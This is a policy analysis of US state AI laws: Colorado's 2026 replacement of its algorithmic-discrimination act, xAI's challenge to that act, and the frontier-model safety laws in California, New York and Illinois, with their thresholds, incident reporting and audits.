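Governor Polis had asked for changes when he signed the law, and Attorney General Phil Weiser also urged lawmakers to amend it, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Agreeing on the changes was hard. In the 2025 regular session Senator Rodriguez, the law's sponsor, tried again with SB 25-318, which died under pressure from the technology industry, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026). Polis then called a special session for August, partly to consider amendments. The legislature's only change to the law was to delay its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

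In October 2025 a working group that Polis had set up began looking for a compromise. CAID lists the group's members as representatives of consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capitalists. On March 17, 2026, the group unanimously proposed repealing the law and replacing it with rules on notice, correction and human review.

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, less than two weeks before the session had to end. According to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed it 34–1 on May 7 and the House passed it 57–6 on May 9. The Senate accepted the House's changes on May 12, again by 34–1, and Polis signed the bill on May 14. The replacement received more votes than the original law, which passed in 2024 with final votes of 28–7 in the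 Senate and 41–22 in the House.

Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that attempts to amend the law spanned two years and three sessions. Most of the delay came before the interested parties had agreed on a replacement, so it may reflect their disagreement more than lock-in. Once they agreed, the legislature passed the bill eleven days after its introduction.

The June 30 deadline probably shaped the agreement. If the legislature did nothing, the original law would take effect, with the assessments and the duty of care that businesses had spent two years fighting. Businesses therefore had a reason to accept some regulation in exchange for a repeal, and consumer groups had something to trade. This is an inference, but it would explain why groups with such different interests could all support the same text.

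### xAI's lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser in federal court to stop Colorado from enforcing the 2024 law against it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), xAI made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. It argued that the law would force developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects like racial justice instead of seeking objective truth. It also objected that the law's definition of discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

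The US government joined the suit on xAI's side on April 24. It argued that the law was itself discriminatory, because a company that has to watch for unequal outcomes will adjust its system until outcomes are equal across groups. The law did not require this, since its duty of care covered only *unlawful* discrimination. But a cautious company might well have equalized outcomes to avoid legal trouble, and no court has ruled on whether that would make the law unconstitutional.

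Weiser agreed to pause enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement on April 27. The order does two things that still matter:

- Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction. This covers the 2024 law and any replacement enacted in the same session.
- xAI has to make that request within 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking" for the 2024 law or its replacement.

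*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the deadline as June 11, four weeks after Polis signed the new law. The wording fits better with a deadline counted from when the attorney general adopts the rules. The docket does too, since by mid-November it showed no such request and no ruling against xAI for missing a deadline. If this reading is correct and the rules become final in late December, xAI could file in late January 2027, and Weiser's office could not act on violations until some time after that, even though the new law will be in effect.

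Colorado's replacement law removed many of the provisions xAI challenged in its lawsuit, which could make some or all of the company's claims moot, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

Davis Wright Tremaine names xAI's suit as one of the pressures that led to the repeal. The suit can't explain the new law's basic design, because the working group had published its proposal 23 days before xAI sued. But it could have made legislators more eager to finish, and a pause in enforcement weakened the position of anyone hoping to use the June deadline to get a stricter bill.

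### What the new law kept and dropped

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and computes outputs, such as scores or recommendations, that people use to make, guide or assist decisions about individuals. Most duties apply only if the ADMT "materially influences" a consequential decision.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
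|---|---|---|
| **Kept, with changes** | | |
| Trigger | Consequential decision in eight fields | Consequential decision in seven fields; legal services removed |
| Parties | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers, with more exceptions for developers |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, though a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
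| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| **Dropped** | | |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments and risk programs | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| "Algorithmic discrimination" as a legal term | Yes | No |

Colorado's new law keeps two of the three parts of the old law's regulatory framing, the trigger and the parties. It removes the third, the harm of algorithmic discrimination, and defines no other harm in its place. The new law gives people information and a chance to object, but whether the decision was wrong depends on other laws.

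The new law also changed the test for how much the software must influence a decision. Under the 2024 law, a factor could be "substantial" if it was *capable* of altering the outcome. Now an output must be more than a trivial factor and must *affect* the outcome, for example by ranking applicants. The law firm ZwillGen calls the new test somewhat narrower.

The law exempts many other uses entirely, including routine scheduling, customer service triage, advertising, fraud prevention, cybersecurity, and tools used only to summarize or organize information for human review. Most health care providers and insurers are exempt in their main work, but not in hiring. EPIC complains that many of the industries most likely to use these tools do not have to follow the rules.

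The new law goes further in a few respects. It covers prices and other terms if they are bad enough to effectively deny someone access to housing, insurance or another listed service. It also protects people who live outside Colorado if a business there is deciding on their access to an opportunity in the state. A human who reviews a decision must have training and the authority to change it, must look at the relevant primary evidence, and must not simply default to the software's output.

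Alston & Bird point out that small businesses have lost their exemption. The effect is limited because the exemption was mostly from assessments and risk programs, which Colorado no longer requires of anyone.

Under the 2024 law, the retailer whose software scores job applicants would have had to assess every year whether the software treated older applicants unfairly. The new law doesn't require it to check at all. The retailer has to post a notice, tell rejected applicants within 30 days what role the software played, and let them correct their data and ask for a human review. An applicant who suspects age discrimination can still sue under existing law, but the new law adds rules for how a court divides the blame. The vendor pays a share if the retailer used the software as intended, and neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

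That helps an applicant who already has a case, but it is hard for applicants to find out that they have one. A rejected applicant can learn that software gave them a low score, but not that it gives most people over fifty a low score. The old law's impact assessment was meant to uncover such patterns, and nothing in the new law replaces it.

Enforcement has also become gentler. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's own duties, and until 2030 the office generally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation is knowing or repeated or can't be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming the department would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. From January 2028, the attorney general must report every year how many actions the office has brought and how many chances to fix violations it has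 offered. These reports would give other states some of the evidence that the 2024 law never produced.

### California as a source

California was already using the term "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT). Its privacy regulator finalized ADMT rules in 2025, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) calls them the new law's "closest state analog". Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, also sees a resemblance, since both combine notice with choices for consumers.

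California's and Colorado's definitions begin almost identically, with technology that processes personal information and uses computation. Both states require notice before a business uses the technology. California's test for genuine human involvement resembles Colorado's test for human review. In both, the person must understand the output, look at other relevant information and have the authority to change the result.

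But *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) shows that the two states use the human test for opposite purposes. California regulates only technology that "substantially replaces" human decisions, so a business can avoid the rules by having a qualified person make the decision. In Colorado, a person's involvement does not remove the duties if the software affected the outcome. If a trained loan officer reads each application along with a computer-generated risk score and then decides, California's rules don't apply, but Colorado's may.

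| | California's rules | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Which organizations | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue | Any size, including nonprofits |
| Role of the software | Substantially replaces a human decision | Materially influences a decision |
| Insurance and public benefits | Not covered | Covered |
| Opting out | Yes, unless the business offers a human appeal or another exception applies | No |
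| Duties on developers | None comparable | Documentation for deployers |

Colorado's drafters probably took the name and part of the definition from California, since they are unlikely to have chosen the same phrase by chance. The evidence that they borrowed the rest is weaker. Colorado's 2024 law already included notice, correction and human review, and its privacy act already regulated profiling in similar decisions. The shared start date is weak evidence too, because many laws begin on January 1.

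If this is right, the first state to act does not always set the terms for others. Colorado acted first, California wrote narrower rules the following year, and Colorado then adopted California's vocabulary.

### Rival accounts of the change

Businesses and their lawyers mostly describe the repeal as the correction of a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the old duties burdensome and says critics found the law too complex. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, describes the replacement as an attempt to answer complaints about broad scope, cost and uncertainty. The sponsors presented the replacement as a continuation of earlier work rather than a retreat. James Coleman, the Senate president, said in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that it reflected "years of work to find the right policy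 framework".

EPIC thinks Colorado gave up important protections, including the testing requirements and the duty of care. It also notes that Polis had supported a Republican plan to ban state AI regulation for ten years, which Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed. On this account, the law failed because powerful opponents never accepted it.

These accounts agree about what changed but disagree about whether the old duties were worth their cost, which nobody had a chance to measure. The working group's unanimous vote doesn't settle the question, because the consumer representatives may have been persuaded that notice and review would work better, or may have thought this was the most they could get.

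### The dispute over the new rules

The new law requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, and allows rules that define "materially influence." The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) lists informal comments until July 13, draft rules on August 11, and a public hearing on October 26. The attorney general's office published a revised draft on October 6. The same rules will implement a separate 2026 law on chatbots.

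The US Chamber of Commerce objected to much of the draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the Chamber that the rules would presume a tool's output influenced a decision whenever the output concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and the decision was consistent with it. If a loan officer saw a "high risk" label and refused the loan, the rules would presume the software influenced the decision, even if the officer would have refused anyway because of the applicant's debts. Crenshaw says this presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalizes tools for being accurate.

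Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. But the draft lets the bank rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. Unlike the applicant, the bank has the relevant records. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the loan officer was thinking. Legislators had the same argument over rubber-stamping in 2024, when they debated "controlling" and "substantial" factors, and repealing the old law did not end it.

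Another dispute is over whether deployers must name the particular sources of the personal data they used, such as a data broker or a former employer. The draft would require this, but Crenshaw wants them to disclose only categories. The statute lists "types, categories, and sources" as separate items, which suggests that categories alone are not enough. The Chamber's objection to tracing data through every earlier supplier is stronger, because the statute requires this information only to the extent that the developer has supplied what the deployer needs.

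The Chamber's complaint about human review is less convincing. Crenshaw writes that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software. More detailed rules on these points would therefore have some basis in the law.

Businesses also want more time to comply. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar requests from groups in technology, banking and other industries. Weiser's office offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind the office in later cases.

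EPIC and two other advocacy groups called the draft a step forward but warned that deployers could still use parts of it to avoid responsibility.

### Which channels operated

The clearest evidence is for lawmakers reusing old text to make drafting easier. SB 26-189 "repeals and reenacts" the same part of Colorado's code but keeps much of the old wording. Its list of excluded technologies, which includes calculators, firewalls and spell-checking, closely follows the 2024 list. The exception for "narrow procedural tasks", which came from the EU's AI Act, also remains. So does an exception for chatbots with a suitable use policy, although the policy must now prohibit using the output in consequential decisions rather than prohibit discriminatory or harmful content.

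Reusing the old text saved work, but it did not stop legislators from changing the policy. In that last edit, the drafters kept the sentence but removed its reference to harm. They also made the list of excluded technologies more effective by removing the condition that had left it with almost nothing to exempt.

The survival of "consequential decision" is only weak evidence that reused definitions are hard to change. Colorado kept the phrase and most of the fields but replaced the test. The old definition covered decisions with a material legal or similarly significant effect, while the new one covers decisions about access, eligibility, selection and pay. No court had interpreted the old definition, and Colorado rewrote it thoroughly within weeks, which suggests that changing it was easy. The phrase probably survived because the working group still thought it identified the right decisions.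 Colorado's repeal does not affect the states that borrowed similar terms, so those terms could outlast the law that made them well known.

Compliance spending did not keep the law from being replaced. Some companies had prepared for it, and Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* advises them to check whether their programs need updating. Alston & Bird expects some to keep assessing their systems voluntarily. But the business groups on record wanted the law changed. Most of the cost still lay ahead, as for the example company that has not yet spent its $400,000, and each delay gave companies another reason to wait. The approaching deadline therefore made businesses fight the law harder, whereas the theory of lock-in predicts that they would eventually accept the rules.

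The law's defenders had a modest effect at most. The law had not yet helped anyone, so there were no beneficiaries to organize. Its supporters were groups like EPIC that had wanted such a law before it existed. They could not save the duty of care, and the sponsor himself introduced the bill that removed it. However, Colorado replaced the law instead of only repealing it, perhaps partly because of the consumer groups' seats on the working group and the June deadline. A legislature led by Democrats might also have wanted notice and human review even without the 2024 law.

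So the discrimination framing was not locked in, at least in the state that adopted it first. This is a limited test of the theory, because three of the four channels have little force until a law has operated for a while. The replacement could be much harder to leave than the first law if it takes effect as planned. After January 1, 2027, companies will pay for notices and reviews, people will begin to use them, and courts may have to decide what it means to "materially influence" a decision.

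## The laws on catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

While Colorado argued over its discrimination law, three larger states passed laws on catastrophic risk. California acted first, in September 2025. New York then rewrote its bill to match California's law, and in 2026 Illinois borrowed from both and added yearly audits. New York and Illinois copied California's duties as well as its definitions, whereas other states took little more than definitions from Colorado's law.

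### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the bill by Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was much stricter than anything that followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, explains that the bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train, plus some cheaper models made by fine-tuning larger ones. Its shutdown requirement extended to copies of a model. It would also have put duties on outside auditors and on companies that rent out computing clusters, including a duty for those companies to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have thought this too burdensome.

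In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He commissioned a report from outside experts, which came out in June 2025. According to CSIS, it emphasized transparency and suggested third-party testing of models and whistleblower protections.

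Wiener's next bill, SB 53, covered transparency and whistleblowing but left out the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing companies. In July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator but removed it from the final text. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

SB 53 does not really answer the objection in the veto message, because it keeps the 10^26 threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues. Arguably, though, a law that only requires disclosure promises less and so creates less false security. The main change between the two bills was how much they demanded of developers, and that probably mattered more to the outcome than the question of small models.

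### How SB 53 works

The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, sets out a procedure that a developer can follow step by step.

1. Count the computing. The 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model includes any later training, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations at first crosses the line if its developer spends another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning.
2. Check the revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.
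3. Publish a framework. A large developer must publish, follow and review every year a document on how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects the model from theft.
4. Report before release. Any frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses. A large one must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.
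5. Report on internal use. Companies often use a model themselves before they sell it. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from this, normally every three months.
6. Report incidents. Any frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

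A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

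A central case of catastrophic risk under these laws is a chatbot that helps someone grow and spread a pathogen, a case that Colorado's law barely covered. But the definition excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes outbreaks that could harm at most forty people and anything done with a model below the threshold.

SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and safeguards, then requires them to follow what they chose. It does not ban the release of dangerous models. If a large developer breaks its own framework, misleads the public about it or fails to report an incident, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Each fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so bad publicity may worry companies more. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because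 they can't be fined for breaking commitments they never made.

The penalty clause covers only large developers. A startup that had raised billions of dollars but earned little would have to report incidents, though the clause provides no fine for failing to do so.

Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents get special protection. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Employees who do other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

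### How New York's bill came to match California's

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's law. The bill, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, was stricter. It would have barred companies from releasing unsafe models, and it covered companies based on their spending on computing rather than their revenue.

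Governor Kathy Hochul began negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with text taken "nearly verbatim" from SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She treated this as her best offer, but the sponsors at first could not accept it. Hochul and the sponsors reached a deal in December 2025, and she signed the original bill on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it the next year. She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

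The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 version and puts California's definitions in its place almost word for word. But the sponsors did win some changes:

- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, not 15 days, and the clock starts once they have good reason to believe that one has happened.
- The framework must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" risks, where California's has to describe only how it "approaches" them.
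- A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the law, and large developers pay for it.
- Large developers may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that identifies their owners and contacts.

The sponsors gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models and the test based on computing costs. Route Fifty points out that many AI developers attract huge investments but earn little, and that the sponsors' test would also have covered Chinese companies, which tend to have lower revenues. Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling". His claim is fair for reporting and supervision, but New York came no closer than California to limiting what a developer may release.

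### What Illinois copied and added

According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, Illinois's SB 315 began in January 2025 as a different text. The Senate replaced all of it by amendment before passing the bill on May 21, 2026. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the House passed the bill unanimously, only five senators voted against it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

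The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* clearly draws on both earlier laws. It takes California's definitions, the ten subjects a framework must cover, and whistleblower protection, which New York had not copied. The 72-hour deadline, the filing requirement and the higher penalties come from New York.

Its main addition is a yearly audit, starting in 2028. A large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

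| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | | | |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Ten subjects | Same ten | Same ten, from 2028 |
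| **Changed** | | | |
| Ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower clause | Yes, with special rules for lawsuits | No | Yes, without those rules |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Filing and fees | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
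| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, in part |

TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the audits would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. In 2023, Workday made a similar argument against outside audits of hiring software. The objection is partly right, because the statute refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field that has hardly any. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise.

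But the auditor's task is narrower than TechNet suggested. The audits confirm that companies follow "their own standards", according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, pass its audit and release a model that is "still a risky thing to have out in the world".

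### Who carried the text from state to state

The legislators differed from state to state, but some advocates worked in more than one. *Artificial intelligence models*, the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, names three outside sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Wisor's group therefore worked on both the California and the Illinois laws. According to CNHI, a newspaper publisher, Wisor testified in Illinois that three leading companies had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon.

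AI companies also helped spread these laws between states. Anthropic had published its own proposal for a transparency law and, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, claims to have been the first AI lab to support SB 315.

OpenAI took longer to reach that position. In August 2025 its head of global affairs asked Newsom, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains only a narrow version of this idea, which lets the state accept a federal standard for incident reporting if it is at least as strict as its own.

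By April 2026 OpenAI was backing a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass in a state that had led on AI regulation. WIRED reports that Lehane later called the company's blanket support for the bill an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the liability shield. OpenAI then endorsed SB 315.

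In July OpenAI called its position "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) asked states to pass "laws that mirror one another" until they add up to a national standard. Lehane listed safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits as the essential parts of these laws, and warned of "policy creep" if states add much more.

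OpenAI may have embraced a mild template to head off a harsher one, and the warning about policy creep is consistent with that motive. But OpenAI also endorsed audits that neither California nor New York required, which a company that wanted only the weakest possible law would not have done. Its stated interest in one set of rules is also believable, since it would otherwise have to follow several.

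### Learning, emulation or a shared market

Neither New York nor Illinois can have learned much from the results of California's law. Governor Hochul proposed using its text in New York before the law had taken effect, and Illinois passed its bill less than five months after it did. California's emergency office does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until January 2027, and the underlying reports are confidential.

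Political learning occurred mostly within California. After the governor vetoed a strict bill, Wiener wrote a milder one that the governor signed. Hochul could then offer New York's legislators a text that had already become law despite opposition from the largest AI companies.

Emulation may explain some of the borrowing. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Another Illinois frontier bill opens with findings that nearly repeat California's. The Illinois General Assembly text replaces "Californians" with "Illinoisans" in the passage praising AI's benefits and omits the reference to wildfires. But SB 315 does not look like blind copying, because its drafters took different parts from each state and wrote a long new section on audits.

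The shared market explains more of the similarity between these laws. A frontier developer sells the same model across the country, so once it has written a framework for California, it needs very little extra work to meet an identical duty in New York, but more to meet a different one. Companies therefore have a reason to accept laws that copy California's and oppose those that differ, and a governor who wants to pass a law without a long battle has a reason to start from the text companies already follow. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimated the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market, which makes them hard for a developer to avoid.

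A company would gain little by leaving New York, because the state's law applies to any model developed, deployed or operated there, wherever the company is based. That weakens the argument about lost investment that Governor Youngkin used against Virginia's discrimination bill.

The duties in catastrophic-risk laws spread while Colorado's did not, partly because they required less new work from fewer companies. Colorado's law would have given new work to a great many employers, banks and landlords. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of developers, and the law's findings acknowledge that the major ones were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. According to CSIS, state laws, the EU's code and company policies developed together, with many of the same experts, companies and advocacy groups involved, so some of the resemblance comes from a common source.

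A shared market can also slow diffusion. If a developer publishes its framework and its Illinois audit on its website, people in Ohio can read them too. Legislators in other states may reasonably decide that their residents already get most of the benefit and use their short sessions for other issues.

### Other states and California's SB 813

As of late October 2026, AEI still counted only three states with such laws. CSIS, whose analysis runs through June, describes two pending bills. Massachusetts's S. 2630 follows SB 53 closely, including its revenue threshold. Michigan's HB 4668 would require outside audits and uses a different test, covering a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer spent more than $100 million on models over the previous year. CSIS thinks this test may be an attempt to cover systems like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only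 about $6 million to train. The bill was at an early stage, and CSIS expects that its stricter parts may not last.

California has returned to third-party evaluation, which it had dropped from SB 53. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, on "independent verification organizations", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. CIO Dive reports that the law establishes how these organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that a companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. California's measures provide a framework for assessments, whereas Illinois requires large developers to undergo them.

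SB 813 was very different in April 2025, when it offered civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body approved by the attorney general had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the final law the first of its kind in the nation, although CSIS had already reported that Virginia and Connecticut had enacted a verification model. Those two states may be starting a separate line of diffusion, based on who checks an AI system rather than on the size of the model.

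### Whether the template is becoming hard to leave

CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like it once California settled on a text. That is possible, but the same companies lobbied against the same provisions in each state, which could have produced the same result without any lock-in.

Illinois helps to tell these explanations apart. It was the third state to use the common text, and it easily added a costly duty with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the text itself is not hard to change. So far, states seem able to build on the template when the largest developers agree, but much less able when those developers object, as they did to bans on releasing dangerous models.

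The computing threshold may be harder to change. Three state laws still use it, although the Biden executive order it came from is no longer in force. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that as of May 2026 three models were above the threshold of 10^26 operations and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply. The first figure may well be too low, because SB 53 does not make developers disclose how much computing they used. But as methods improve, developers may be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing, and the laws would not cover them.

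California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, including the threshold and the revenue cutoff, but it can't change them itself. New York's office can begin recommending changes in 2028 and Illinois's agency in 2029, so changing the definitions in all three states would require action by three legislatures. But one large state could lower its threshold alone, and developers that sell nationwide would have to comply. New York also has more room to adjust because its office can consider additional reporting rules without a new statute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

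Critics and defenders disagree most about whether to require disclosure before setting any limits. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which requires companies to disclose risks and lets others judge those risks. It contrasts this with Colorado's 2024 law, which it sees as an attempt to tell developers what their models should say.

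The analogy with securities is imperfect because investors can avoid a disclosed risk by not buying the stock, while people can't avoid a pandemic by reading a safety framework. Disclosure protects the public only if officials, journalists or customers put pressure on the developer, or if legislators later use the information to set limits.

CSIS illustrates the gap with Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that in April 2026 the company chose to give it only to selected organizations. No authority could have forced that decision, and another company might have released the model. CSIS also cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The laws allow companies to write their own practices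 into their frameworks, and the index shows how uneven those practices were. It predates the laws, so it doesn't show that they have failed.

The laws' focus on a few large developers spares small companies, which was one of SB 53's stated aims, and made the laws easier to pass. It also means that the regulated companies are rich and well organized. Unlike Colorado's 2024 law, the frontier laws already have defenders with something to gain from keeping them as they are. One is OpenAI, which wants a national standard and has publicly asked states not to add much. The strength of that defense will be tested if a legislature tries to turn disclosure into a power to block a release.

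## Whether attention to discrimination displaced attention to catastrophe

By October 2026 three states had laws on catastrophic risk and forty-seven did not. One possible reason is that discrimination took up time that legislators could otherwise have spent on catastrophe. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Legislators have too little time and staff to deal with every problem that AI might cause.
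2. Issues compete for that time, so one gains attention at another's expense.
3. Bills on discrimination and bills on catastrophic risk need the same hearings, staff and sponsors.
4. Therefore, a state that passes a discrimination law early is less likely to pass a catastrophic-risk law later.

An early discrimination law would take attention away from catastrophic risk only if legislators had to keep returning to it. Otherwise, passing the law could settle the issue and free up time for others. Colorado's legislators did have to return to their law, but that was because it was so contested.

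### How scarce legislative time is

The first premise is mostly true. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, counted AI bills in 43 states during the 2023 and 2024 sessions. Legislatures with more staff, longer sessions and higher pay tended to introduce more bills, especially under Democratic control, while Idaho, Kentucky and North Dakota introduced one each. Virginia was one exception, ranking 33rd on these measures of capacity but fifth in the number of AI bills.

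But introducing a bill takes little of the legislature's time, and the number of bills can grow with interest in the subject, so more bills on discrimination need not mean fewer on other subjects. In *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan cite counts of 86 bills on private-sector AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025. Time for hearings and floor votes is more limited, and only about 9% of the 210 bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025 became law. Competition is therefore more likely to affect which bills pass than which ones legislators introduce.

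Displacement is also more plausible in Colorado, with its short legislative session and smaller staff, than in California. A full-time legislature like California's can work on several AI bills at once.

### Whether issues compete

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that public attention is close to a zero-sum game. People can worry about only a few problems at once, so a new one gains concern at the expense of an old one. For two issues, the model is

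$$\Delta P_t = b\,M_{t-1}Q_{t-1} - c\,N_{t-1}P_{t-1}$$

Here $P$ is the share of people who call the first issue the country's most important problem, and $Q$ is the share who choose the second. $M$ and $N$ are the amounts of news about the first and second issues. News about either issue leads some people who were worried about the other to switch to it. If the issues compete, $b$ and $c$ should both be positive.

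Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, using polls and 48 weeks of news from June 1990 to April 1991. News about the deficit reduced concern about the war, and vice versa. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, though two of those four were not statistically significant.

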